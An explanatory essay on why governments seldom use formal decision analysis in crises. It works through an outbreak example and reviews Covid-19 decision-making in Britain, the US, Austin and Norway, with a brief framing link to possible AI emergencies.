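# Why governments rarely use formal decision analysis in crises, and what that means for AI emergencies

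## What is formal decision analysis, and what would it do in a crisis?

Decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing among options when outcomes are uncertain and goals conflict. An analyst lists the options, assigns probabilities and values to their possible outcomes, and uses these to compare the options. The field took shape in American universities in the late 1950s and 1960s, and its early practitioners worked on business, oil drilling, medicine and public policy. Governments seldom use it in crises, even though they must choose quickly, on thin evidence, with lives and livelihoods at stake. Covid-19 is the best-documented case. In the summer of 2020, the econometrician Charles Manski (2020) wrote in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that he knew of no benefit-cost analysis that used decision theory to inform the choice of pandemic policy. Governments may face the same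 kind of choice in an AI emergency, an event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and a government must act within hours to weeks.

Two Americans, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard, gave the field its name. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls losing faith in statistics while teaching it at Columbia University, because the standard methods dealt with drawing inferences from data and offered little help with making decisions. At Harvard Business School, he and a colleague, Robert Schlaifer, developed a version of statistics that treated the judgements of managers and engineers as probabilities. Many statisticians thought such opinions too soft to use in calculations. The statistician Jimmy Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Howard, at Stanford, came up with the name "decision analysis" independently and published it in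 1966. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, he founded the Decision Analysis Group at the research institute SRI the same year. Raiffa's textbook followed in 1968.

### The steps

An analysis begins by setting the frame, which covers who decides, by when, and what they want to achieve. The next step is to list the options. Both steps matter a good deal in practice, because a calculation can't pick an option that nobody listed. But they sound trivial, and Raiffa later admitted that he had neglected them in the 1968 book because he loved the mathematics.

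Then the analyst asks what might happen under each option and how likely it is. A new crisis rarely has a long record of similar cases, so the analyst has to rely on experts' degrees of belief for the probabilities. Raiffa and his students collected many such estimates, largely from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford, and found the experts willing to give them but overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it about a third of the time. To reduce this overconfidence, the researchers asked the same question in more than one way and confronted the expert with any contradiction.

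Valuing the outcomes is usually the uncomfortable part. Lost school days, deaths and bankruptcies have to go on a common scale, or on separate scales with stated weights, and somebody has to say how much of one is worth how much of another. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 reviewing the methods behind reports at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and found that analysts often gave too little attention to competing objectives.

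With those pieces in place, the comparison is arithmetic. The last step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the answer changes. A case in Phillips's *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025) shows why this step matters. A British manufacturer's best-selling product, which brought in 70% of its revenue, had nearly killed a user, yet over 11 months the board had rejected every proposal to redesign it. Phillips drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each uncertain event, and the managing director took it to the board. Several directors disputed the probabilities and the financial figures. Phillips's software recalculated the tree with their numbers, and the old product came out ahead only if the board accepted three changes to the inputs at once, which no director did. The board approved the new design at that meeting without agreeing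 on the inputs.

This is a consultant's account of their own success, and the company had most of a year to achieve it. But the method can be quick. Phillips also describes an American firm that took about 20 managers through a full analysis in three days.

### An outbreak, worked through

Suppose a new disease has appeared abroad and a government must choose between acting now, with closures and border controls, and waiting. The government measures all losses, including deaths, on one scale. Acting now leads to a loss of 40 whether the disease proves severe or mild. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 if it is severe and 5 if it is mild. Experts estimate a 30% chance that the disease is severe.

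| | Loss if severe | Loss if mild | Expected loss | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 | 33.5 | 100 | 60 |

The expected loss of waiting is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5, against 40 for acting, so on average waiting is better. If p is the chance of severe disease, the two options tie when 100p + 5(1 − p) = 40, which gives p = 35/95, or about 37%, and acting is better if p is higher. Acting also becomes better if the loss from waiting in a severe outbreak is 122 instead of 100. Neither change is large given how uncertain early outbreak data are, and a minister who is advised to wait should be told this too.

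The minister might prefer to find out more first. If the government could learn for certain whether the disease was severe before deciding, it would act if it was severe and lose 40, and wait if it was mild and lose 5. The expected loss would be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5, which is 18 less than the 33.5 expected without that knowledge. This difference is the value of perfect information, and no study of severity can be worth more. A real study would be worth less. One that is right eight times in ten, whether the disease is severe or mild, reduces the expected loss to 24, so it is worth 9.5. If waiting for its results would add more than 9.5 to the expected loss, the government should decide without it.

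Researchers have run this calculation on real diseases. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* (2017) studies a hypothetical UK outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease. Resolving every uncertainty about vaccination beforehand would be expected to save £55 million and spare about 222,000 animals from culling. Over 85% of the saving comes from knowing how many animals vets could vaccinate per day, which a government could find out years before any outbreak. For Ebola, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (2019) estimates that perfect information would reduce cases by 18.7% on a low budget and 57.3% on a high one, so information is worth more to a government with the money to act on it.

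Better information can also be worth nothing. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* (2023), on intensive care at the onset of Covid-19, put the value of perfect information at 0 to 65 beds, depending on how much weight the analysis gave to the harm to other patients when Covid-19 patients took the new beds. When it gave that harm no weight, the value was zero, so there was no reason to wait for better data.

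So far the example has used one decision rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Two other rules lead to a different choice here. The "least bad worst case" rule (maximin, in the literature) compares only the worst outcome of each option, a loss of 40 for acting and 100 for waiting, so the government acts. The "smallest maximum regret" rule compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice available in the same circumstances. Acting when the disease is mild brings a loss of 40 instead of 5, a regret of 35. Waiting when it is severe brings a loss of 100 instead of 40, a regret of 60. Acting has the smaller maximum regret, so the government acts under this rule too.

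These two rules ignore the 30%, which makes them attractive when nobody trusts that figure. Manski stresses that they agree only in special cases. If acting cost 80, for instance, the worst-case rule would still favor acting, because its worst outcome would be 80 rather than 100. The regret rule would favor waiting, because acting against a mild disease would now waste 75, while waiting through a severe one would lose only 20 more than acting. Manski has mostly worked with the regret rule. An obvious weakness of the worst-case rule is that whoever adds the most frightening scenario to the list can end up controlling the choice.

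Given the same facts, the government waits under one rule and acts under two others, and arithmetic cannot settle which rule is right. A toy analysis of school closures in *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) likewise gives anything from 10 to 20 weeks depending on the rule. But to use the method, someone has to state a probability, a trade-off and a decision rule, whereas in an ordinary meeting a minister can choose to wait without stating any of them. The paper presents this as the main benefit. Policymakers don't have to obey a formula. A minister can reach a tentative decision by any mixture of intuition, advice and imitation, and then check whether some formal rule would justify it. The minister can cite such a rule to a later inquiry, and has a reason to reconsider if there isn't one.

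### Predictions, triggers and playbooks

People often mistake other tools, especially predictive models, for decision analysis. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published forecasts of how two strategies would affect hospitals in Britain and the United States: mitigation, which slows an epidemic, and suppression, which drives case numbers down and keeps them there. The team wrote that it had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, but it recommended suppression, and press coverage suggested that both governments changed course as a result. Manski objects that a forecast of hospital demand cannot support a policy conclusion by itself. In terms of the outbreak table, the team had estimated the 100 but not the 40. Suppression may still have been the right choice, as Manski acknowledges.

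A decision model combines predictions with stated goals to rank the options. It does not have to convert every outcome into a single unit. For example, *The decision uncertainty toolkit* (2025) starts from a policy objective, such as keeping the number of people who need hospital care below the number of beds, and measures the risk that each policy will miss it.

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed beforehand, for starting a specified action. Officials can use a decision model to set one. They cannot observe a 37% chance of severe disease, but they can observe the share of confirmed cases that end up in hospital and work out in advance what share would push their estimate past 37%. A trigger set this way takes the trade-off into account, but many triggers are set without such a calculation. More than 700 American schools closed during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and *Variability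 in school closure decisions in response to 2009 H1N1* (Klaiman, Kraemer and Stoto, 2011) found wide variation in the triggers, the reasons behind them and who had the authority to close a school. The economist Lars Peter Hansen, one of Berger's co-authors, argues in Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* for tying steps such as reopening businesses to case numbers or vaccination rates, partly so that the public does not have to guess what comes next.

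A playbook sets out roles, questions and possible actions for a type of crisis, usually without ranking the actions. In the outbreak example, it would list whom to call, questions such as how severe the disease is, and options such as border controls. Officials would still have to choose between acting and waiting. A government can therefore have excellent forecasts and a detailed playbook without having done any decision analysis.

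### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The 30% in the example came from unnamed experts, and in a real outbreak people would start by disputing it. Berger and colleagues separate three layers of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty within a model. Even if 30% is exactly right, nobody knows which way the disease will turn out, just as nobody knows the next roll of a fair die. Model ambiguity is uncertainty about which model is right. Model misspecification is the chance that every model being considered is wrong, perhaps because all the modellers assumed that the new disease spreads like influenza.

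Uncertainty about which model is right can change the decision even when the average forecast stays the same. Suppose one team puts the chance of severe disease at 20% and another at 40%. Weighted equally, they average 30%, and waiting is still the better choice. A more cautious government might judge each option by the model least favourable to it. Waiting then has an expected loss of 43, compared with 40 for acting, so the government acts. In other cases the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (2014) compares four ways of controlling foot-and-mouth under three rival assumptions about how the infection spreads, and the same strategy has the lowest expected cost under two of them. A government unsure which of those two is right could adopt that strategy without waiting for scientists to agree.

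People seem to treat the layers differently. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 125 students, who could win €20 by betting on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. Sometimes the students knew the odds of facing each of two possible decks, sometimes they knew the two possibilities but not the odds, and sometimes they could not rule out a deck of some other make-up. On average they gave up 8.4% of their expected winnings to avoid not knowing the odds, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility that neither deck was the right one. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the distinction. Betting on cards is very different from managing a pandemic, but the result suggests that a single figure of 30% leaves out something decision makers care about.

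Whether they should care is an old dispute. On the Bayesian view, a rational person can always express ignorance as a probability, and the 30% already includes all the doubt. Berger and colleagues reply that this forces policymakers to give a number without guidance on how to choose it, and never lets them answer "I don't know". Critics of the Bayesian view have since developed rules for the third layer. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule under which the decision maker also considers probabilities that no existing model supports, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the nearest model. Applied to climate policy, the rule leads to stricter limits on emissions. In the outbreak example, it would push towards acting, because acting costs 40 whichever model is true.

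Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. The best-known method for such situations is robust decision making, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. Analysts run a proposed plan through a model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different plausible set of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common and change the plan to deal with them, usually by adding early steps, signs to watch for and follow-up actions. Then they test it again.

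In the outbreak example, such a search might turn up an option missing from the table, which is to expand testing and screen arrivals now, then close things down later if hospitals start to fill. Suppose its loss is 15 if the disease is mild and 60 if it is severe. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 35 for acting now and 60 for waiting, and it has the lowest expected loss if the chance of severe disease is between 20% and about 56%. Two advisers who put that chance at 25% and 50% can therefore both support it without agreeing on the probability. Acting now is still the best choice under the worst-case rule, because its largest loss is 40 and the new option's is 60. Capability-based planning, in which governments build abilities that would be useful in many different emergencies, rests on a similar idea.

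Lempert (2025) goes further in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that under deep uncertainty, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. Robust decision making still requires someone to choose the range of futures, the measure of success and the definition of "robust", and the same plans can rank differently under different definitions. It also requires a working simulation and several rounds of discussion with decision-makers. Most governments could manage that in the years before an emergency, but few could do it from scratch in the first week.

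## Was decision analysis really left unused in the Covid-19 pandemic?

Britain made almost no use of formal decision analysis in the pandemic. Ministers had epidemic models from the first months of 2020 and relied on them heavily, but they hardly ever saw a formal comparison of their options that stated the goals and weighed each option's benefits against its drawbacks. The British case is unusually well documented because a public inquiry has questioned ministers and advisers under oath and obtained many of their papers and messages. There is less evidence from the United States, but it suggests the same.

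### What was ready in January 2020

Both governments had plans, but Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials had assumed that a country ready for flu was ready for anything. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, rejected that assumption in her first report in July 2024. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), her report on how the UK's four governments made their decisions, gives an example. Influenza passes from one person to the next in two to three days, often without symptoms, so contact tracing is not much use against it, though it might be a key measure against another disease. A flu plan can therefore exclude good options before anyone has compared them.

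In 2016, staff of the US National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks. It lists questions to ask and agencies to involve at each stage. One question is whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if they don't, whether the national stockpile should release some. The news site Politico published the playbook in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. An official replied that newer biodefence policies had replaced it. Like most playbooks, it did not rank the possible measures.

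A prototype of a tool that ranked options did exist. On 9 January 2020, 13 days before Britain's scientific advisers first met about the new virus, Shearer, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*, called for governments to build decision models into their pandemic plans. Scientists could already estimate how fast a new disease was spreading and how severe it was, and they could simulate the effects of various measures. But governments' written plans did not explain how to use these estimates and simulations to make decisions during a pandemic.

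Their example concerns antiviral drugs in an Australian influenza pandemic. In a "First Few Hundred" study, health officials follow the earliest confirmed cases and their households, and record when symptoms began and how each case ended. Algorithms use these records to estimate transmissibility and severity, and the estimates show which simulated pandemics most resemble the real one. An intervention model then predicts how different ways of distributing the drugs would perform. That model came out of about 15 years of work and was already the basis of Australia's pandemic plan. The decision model combines the two sets of results to compare the strategies, so its advice reflects the uncertainty in the early data.

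Early data matter because the best use of the drugs depends on how severe the disease is and how fast it spreads. If it is severe but spreads slowly, simulations suggest that handing out antivirals liberally might stop the pandemic, because severe cases come to doctors' attention. If it is mild and spreads fast, the drugs do little to slow it and mainly help the patients who take them. The same system would help officials judge when they knew enough to end the household studies, which take a lot of staff, and move to a more targeted response. Deciding when to end the studies is the value-of-information question from the outbreak example.

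The prototype was a long way from a working system. It used hypothetical early case data and covered only antivirals. Every strategy began at the start of the response and ran until the pandemic ended or the stockpile ran out, so the prototype could not advise on when to start or stop. Shearer's team left social distancing, border screening and infection control for the next stage of the work. Within weeks, governments had to choose among these measures. The team also thought it would be harder to get decision-makers to agree on objectives and on how much weight to give each kind of evidence than to do the technical work, and they wanted governments to settle and rehearse this before an outbreak.

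### Forecasts without a stated aim

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was Britain's main channel for scientific advice and met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, compared modelling by teams from several universities before passing on the results. The models estimated how fast the virus was spreading, how many people might go to hospital or die, and how school closures or a lockdown would change those numbers. Hallett judged the advice to be of high quality.

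The modellers lacked an objective. Hallett found that the government had not clearly stated its policy aims or its "red lines", and that this made the advisers conservative about which measures they modelled. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O spent less time than it should have on detailed modelling of lockdowns in early March 2020, because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Because ministers had not said what outcome they wanted, the advisers could not tell them when to impose restrictions.

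Officials asked many questions, but Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said these were often too detailed for the evidence available. Requests to model very specific scenarios swamped SPI-M-O, while other subgroups received requests too vague to answer. Ministers could not have learned from more modelling of this kind how many fewer infections would justify a closure.

The clearest case came after the first lockdown. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that the government's strategy was to keep the reproduction number, R (the average number of people each infected person infects), below 1 without deciding how many infections it would tolerate. McLean called this half a strategy. Even with R below 1, the number of people who catch the virus depends on how many are infected at the start. If R stays at 0.9, each round of infections is nine-tenths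 the size of the last, and the total is ten times the first round. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 infections therefore reaches about 10,000 before it dies out, and one that starts with 50,000 reaches about 500,000. According to Hallett, the government did not set out an adequate framework, with clear aims and tests for lifting restrictions, until its plan for spring 2021, during the third lockdown.

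SAGE was also inconsistent about stating how confident it was. Its minutes gave one agreed view after each meeting, and only a minority graded the group's confidence in its conclusions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, later said that SAGE should have done this more thoroughly from the start. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, objected that a single agreed view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one. Hallett thought the consensus method worked on balance, since the likely alternative was a prime minister asking which scientist to believe. But the inquiry also asked for minutes to state confidence levels and for ministers to be given a range of possible measures.

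Ministers repeatedly mistook modellers' scenarios for forecasts. A forecast estimates what is likely to happen in the next few weeks, while a scenario explores what would happen if the government did one thing or another. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, meaning the worst that could realistically happen with no countermeasures. The government used them in public to justify a second lockdown in England. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. Like the Imperial College forecasts, these scenarios estimated the harm from not acting, but not its probability or the downsides of acting.

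### The Treasury and the other half of the comparison

Nobody estimated the economic cost of acting either. Britain had no economic counterpart to SAGE, and ministers relied on the Treasury, the finance ministry, where the team that normally coordinates budget policy also coordinated the Covid response, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023). Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the department started without a ready-made toolkit. It modelled some effects of individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work, but it never estimated what a lockdown would cost in jobs or economic activity, or what it would cost not to lock down.

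In September 2020 ministers considered a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to interrupt the rise in infections. In a briefing, Treasury officials told the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" and called the circuit breaker's economic effects catastrophic. They did not analyse what would happen to the economy without it, as infections and deaths rose. In October the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was still writing "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis" on a strategy paper.

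Lombardelli's defence was that nobody could have produced a reliable estimate, because the Treasury did not know how the virus or the restrictions would affect the economy, or how people would behave, and could not settle on a baseline for comparison. Jonathan Price, the Welsh Government's chief economist, similarly said that people were changing their behaviour even without restrictions, which limited how far anyone could put numbers on a package of measures.

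This is a fair argument against a precise figure, but a weaker one against any figure at all. The epidemic modellers had the same problem with behaviour. They usually treated it as constant unless a restriction changed it, which they knew was false, but they still produced numbers that ministers could question. The Treasury did not consult SAGE's behavioural science subgroup. A useful comparison may not even require a forecast of the whole economy. Suppose a long lockdown costs three times as much as a short one. On economic grounds alone, the short one is worth having if it cuts the chance of needing the long one by more than about 33 percentage points. Epidemiologists and economists could have argued about whether a circuit breaker would do that. Johnson came close to this question in his note when he asked what was achieved by "smashing up the economy" without knowing how many times the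 government would have to repeat it.

A single model joining the epidemic to the economy would have answered that question more fully, but the government never developed one. Lombardelli thought such a model was unworkable. Other witnesses said it was possible, and Hallett agreed with them, noting that some models had tried to combine the two. In January 2021 departments received a "toy model", a simplified epidemic model meant to teach officials how infections spread and help them put better questions to SPI-M-O. The Treasury modified it, which alarmed McLean. She had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model and had no confidence in the department's ability to adapt this one. Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. Hallett called that confidence misplaced, and the Treasury has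 conceded that it should have made more use of outside experts.

The British state already had a standard way to value health. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. In 2020 the body that advises the National Health Service in England on new drugs usually accepted those costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY gained, and the Treasury's guide to appraising policies also puts a money value on QALYs. If a restriction saved 50,000 people who would each then live eight more years in full health, it would gain 400,000 QALYs, worth £12 billion at £30,000 each. Ministers could have compared that figure with an estimate of the restriction's economic cost.

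UK officials chose among restrictions without using QALYs to compare them. In July 2020 the health department and other government bodies estimated the QALYs lost to the virus, to delayed treatment and to the effects of lockdown, but their paper added up the harm without ranking the options. There were good reasons for caution, since the threshold used for drugs reflects small changes within a health budget, while a lockdown affects the whole economy. QALYs also give less weight to saving old people, who made up most of the dead. But dropping the usual unit without replacing it left departments with no common basis for argument. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, described a "tug-of-war" in 2020 in which the health department arguably underestimated the damage from lockdowns, while the Treasury underestimated how far a thriving economy depended on controlling the virus. No team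 in the UK government had the job of weighing these effects together until officials set up a Covid-19 Taskforce in late May 2020.

### Scotland, Wales and the United States

Scotland and Wales came a little closer. On 23 April 2020 the Scottish Government published a framework that recognised four kinds of harm: illness and death from the virus, damage to other health care, damage to society, and damage to the economy. Johnson's government had no equivalent. The Scottish framework gave ministers a common list of harms but no weights for comparing them. The Scottish cabinet put limiting the spread of the virus first, reasoning that the other harms would be shorter if infections fell. This rule may often have been right, but Hallett criticised it for discouraging ministers from asking whether another set of measures would do better across all four harms. Kate Forbes, Scotland's finance secretary,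 said that the government often paid people to cope with restrictions when earlier spending on technology for contact tracing or remote schooling might have reduced the harm.

The Welsh Government published its own framework a day after Scotland's and later added indicators that would prompt ministers to consider bringing restrictions back. When the figures passed those levels in October 2020, this was part of the advice for a short national lockdown. Wales therefore had something like a trigger and used it, but the Welsh economists did not produce a fully quantified comparison of the packages on offer. Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at a first meeting of the advisory group what the strategy was, and was never convinced that it was any more specific than reducing harm.

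White House advisers in the United States used predictions in the same way. On television on 31 March 2020, they presented a chart with 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths if the country did nothing and 100,000 to 240,000 with social distancing. President Trump had extended the distancing guidelines two days earlier. The difference in deaths is a strong reason to do something, but the chart did not cover the costs of distancing or compare stricter and looser versions. In April the White House advised states to wait for 14 days of falling cases before reopening, without publishing any comparison with a shorter or longer wait. Congress has not set up a national commission with a remit like Hallett's, so an analysis could in principle have stayed inside the government, but Manski knew of none in the summer of 2020.

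### The "decision tools" in the inquiry's files

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibits include a *Covid-19 Decision Support Tool*, but the title alone is not evidence that ministers had a decision model. The inquiry's website lists the exhibit as undated and gives no author, purpose or record of use. It may or may not be related to another of the inquiry's exhibits, *COVID-19 Decision Tool*, which lawyers showed at a hearing on 7 November 2024.

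The newspaper i reported from the hearing that health officials drew up that second document in March 2020, when the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care was doubling every five to seven days, to help doctors decide who should get treatment first if hospitals ran out of room. Patients scored points for age, from zero for those under 50 to six at the age of 80, and for existing conditions such as heart failure. The tool also graded frailty from one to nine and took off a point for women. The total would have guided the level of care. The tool is a formal rule for ranking patients and doesn't address whether to close schools or lock down.

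Stephen Powis, the medical director of NHS England, told the hearing that nobody ever authorised or released the tool. Officials stopped work on it on 28 March 2020. Powis had concluded that hospitals would not need it, and feared that doctors might use it anyway if it was released. The group behind it later published a version through the Intensive Care Society, a professional body. It is disputed whether the scoring influenced care informally. Nicola Brook, a solicitor for bereaved families, said that the thinking behind the tool had spread and that staff had written off elderly and disabled people as a result.

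Powis advised against trying to write such a tool in the middle of a pandemic again, because officials had no time to discuss it with patients and the public. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, Hallett recommends that the four governments consult the public and then publish a framework for deciding who gets intensive care when beds run out, with agreed triggers for using it. The UK would then have a rule ready before the next pandemic.

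### What the government has promised since

On the larger choices, Hallett asks governments to set clear objectives at the start of an emergency and to have a framework ready that lists possible responses with their likely social and economic consequences. The framework should also state principles, which might include fairness and protecting the most vulnerable. It would cover the first steps of a decision analysis, but she does not ask for weights, probabilities or a stated decision rule. She comes closest to requesting a decision model in the chapter on scientific and economic advice, where she urges the government to develop the ability to build a joint model of the epidemic, health and the economy. Ben Warner, a data scientist who advised Johnson, told the inquiry that the priority should be building up people and skills rather than models.

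In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government (2026) broadly accepts the inquiry's 19 recommendations. It describes a revised crisis manual, the Amber Book, which by default creates one cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. Officials have drafted operating plans for a pandemic taskforce and tested parts of them in a national exercise in autumn 2025. The health department will review the evidence on measures such as distancing, study their side effects on different groups, and develop a "suite of policy options" for future use. This would give ministers written options before the next outbreak, which they lacked in 2020. Hallett's call for a joint model was not among the numbered recommendations, and the government says it has passed findings of that kind to its policy teams for consideration.

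## Where was formal analysis used in the pandemic, and what was different there?

A few governments gave formal analysis to the people choosing Covid-19 restrictions, but its influence varied widely. An analysis counts as available if officials could have read it, consulted if they asked for it or discussed it before choosing, and decisive if they would have chosen differently without it. The last is hard to prove because nobody can observe what they would have chosen without the analysis.

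### Austin's hospital triggers

The strongest case comes from the city government of Austin, Texas, whose metropolitan area has about 2.2 million people. In April 2020 a task force of scientists, hospital managers, health officials and elected politicians began working out when the city should tighten or relax its measures. By 13 May the city was running a staged alert system, which *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang, Sürer et al., 2021) describes in detail.

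The city's leaders settled on two goals: to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, and to keep economically damaging restrictions as short as possible. The modellers simulated the epidemic under four stages, blue, yellow, orange and red. They scored the social and economic harm of each day as 1 in blue, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red. The stage changed when the seven-day average of new Covid-19 hospital admissions crossed a threshold, and each stage lasted at least two weeks. A computer then searched for the thresholds with the lowest total score that kept intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics.

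This let the city avoid the most uncomfortable step in decision analysis, deciding how many days of closure a life was worth. As a result, however, the calculation did not count preventing a death as a benefit as long as there were enough beds. Yang and colleagues call the lower death rate an indirect by-product.

When the team ran the calculation for the year from October 2020, the best triggers were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The typical simulation spent 14 days in red, and the chance of running out of intensive care beds was 2.7%. The team then tested two existing rules that had looked sensible in the same simulations. France's rule, which depended on the share of intensive care beds in use, led to 39 days in red and a 38% chance of running out. Reopening criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute, which used new cases, never led to a shortage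 of beds but led to 42 days in red. The comparison somewhat favored the team's triggers, since neither of the other rules was designed for Austin and the team used the same model to choose its triggers and to compare the rules. Still, the results are a good argument for calculating a threshold instead of choosing a round number.

The city also kept the calculation up to date. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds for Covid-19 patients from 331 to 200, and the modellers lowered the orange and red triggers. To protect public trust, officials did not announce the change until admissions began to rise. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021.

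The strictest stage had much less force than in the simulations, where it stood for a shelter-in-place order that cut transmission by 78%. The City of Austin's public chart, *COVID-19* (2020), offered recommendations. A notice on the Texas Medical Association's website described the guidelines as mainly a way to help individuals protect themselves and others, though they would also inform the health department's advice on restrictions. The state's governor, Greg Abbott, had barred local officials from setting stricter rules for restaurants than the state did. When the mayor, Steve Adler, and the head of the county government banned late-night indoor dining over New Year, the state's supreme court blocked the ban within days, as The Texas Tribune (2021) reported. The state's trigger did have legal force in Austin. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, businesses had to cut their occupancy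 from 75% to 50% on 11 January because Covid-19 patients had taken up more than 15% of the region's hospital capacity for seven days.

The triggers therefore came close to determining the stage the city declared and the advice it gave. The City of Austin (2021) order explaining the December move cites the rising average of admissions and the health authority's recommendation. Officials still kept some discretion. Another law firm, Jackson Walker, noted that they also watched how fast cases were doubling and how many patients were in intensive care. The triggers had little power over what had to close.

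By March 2021 the county had reported 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas and 120 in the county that includes Houston. Yang and colleagues credit the alert system with part of the lower death rate. They may be right, but Austin differs from the rest of Texas in age, income and politics, and nobody has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the triggers. The mayor and the city's health authority are among the paper's 16 authors, so they helped assess their own policy.

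### Britain's alert levels

Three days before Austin's system began, Boris Johnson announced a similar-looking system of five alert levels, from 1 (the virus had gone) to 5 (it might overwhelm health services). The UK Government's recovery plan, *Our plan to rebuild*, published the next day, promised that the next easing of restrictions, on 1 June at the earliest, would have to be "warranted by the current alert level" and justified by five tests. Johnson had told the public, "If the alert level won't allow it, we will simply wait".

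The criteria for moving the country between alert levels were still unsettled when the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body responsible for setting them, sent scientific advisers a draft on 25 May. *COVID-19 Alert level change criteria* (2020) proposed moving up from level 3 to 4 above 20,000 confirmed infections a day, and back down below an estimated 10,000. The centre based these figures on contact tracing. Above 20,000 cases a day, tracers would have to reach more than 100,000 people daily, which it thought was too many. But the tracing service was still a pilot, so its capacity was a guess, and confirmed cases had not reached 20,000 a day even at the spring peak. The draft also left out which restrictions went with each level, so officials could not have used it to decide what to do at a given level.

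On the same day Johnson gave ministers a paper proposing to go ahead. The UK Cabinet's *Social Distancing Roadmap* (2020) finds that four of the five tests had been met and that the fifth depended on how the easing was done, but it never mentions the alert level. Two days later Johnson told MPs he hoped the level would fall to 3 the next day. It stayed at 4 because the chief medical officers of all four UK nations opposed the change, according to the BBC's *UK’s chief medical officers dashed PM’s ‘hopes’ to lower Covid alert*. Downing Street later confirmed that Chris Whitty had made the decision, as The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported. Ministers said the country was "transitioning" to level 3 and eased the lockdown anyway.

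The easing may have been defensible, since the best estimate of R was between 0.7 and 1.0. But one of the five tests was whether infections were falling to "manageable levels", and ministers could decide what was manageable. The alert level was the only condition ministers didn't control, and they dropped it the first time it stood in the way of easing. The UK government first published the criteria for the levels in January 2021, eight months after announcing the levels, in *UK COVID-19 alert level methodology* (2021). By December 2021, the BBC's *Covid* (2021) described the levels as "separate and independent" from decisions on restrictions. Austin followed its triggers even though, unlike the British government, it lacked the legal power to back them up.

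### Norway's costings

Norway's finance and health ministers asked for the kind of estimate that the British Treasury thought nobody could reliably produce. They jointly set up an expert group under the economist Steinar Holden (Norwegian government, 2020). The group began on 25 March 2020 and published its first report 13 days later, on 7 April (Holden Group, 2022). That report, Helsedirektoratet's *Samfunnsøkonomisk vurdering av smitteverntiltak* (2020), covers the damage that restrictions did to the economy, the life and health they saved, and the best strategy overall. The group finished a second report, Helsedirektoratet's *Covid-19* (2020), on 22 May.

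Holden explained the results in The Local's *Why Norway won't have a second lockdown* (2020). The group preferred a "keep down" strategy, which relied on testing and contact tracing to hold R below 0.9 with only light restrictions on everyone else. If it worked, it would cost 131 billion kroner between June 2020 and 2023. If tracing failed and Norway needed new lockdowns to hold R at about 0.9, the cost would rise to 386 billion. Holden thought it might then be better to switch to a "brake" strategy, which slows the epidemic without trying to keep cases low.

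In these figures, the gap between success and failure is 255 billion kroner, so each percentage point added to the chance that tracing would work was worth up to about 2.5 billion. A finance ministry can compare that with the price of more tracers. The government could also see from the costings what kind of bad news should make it change course.

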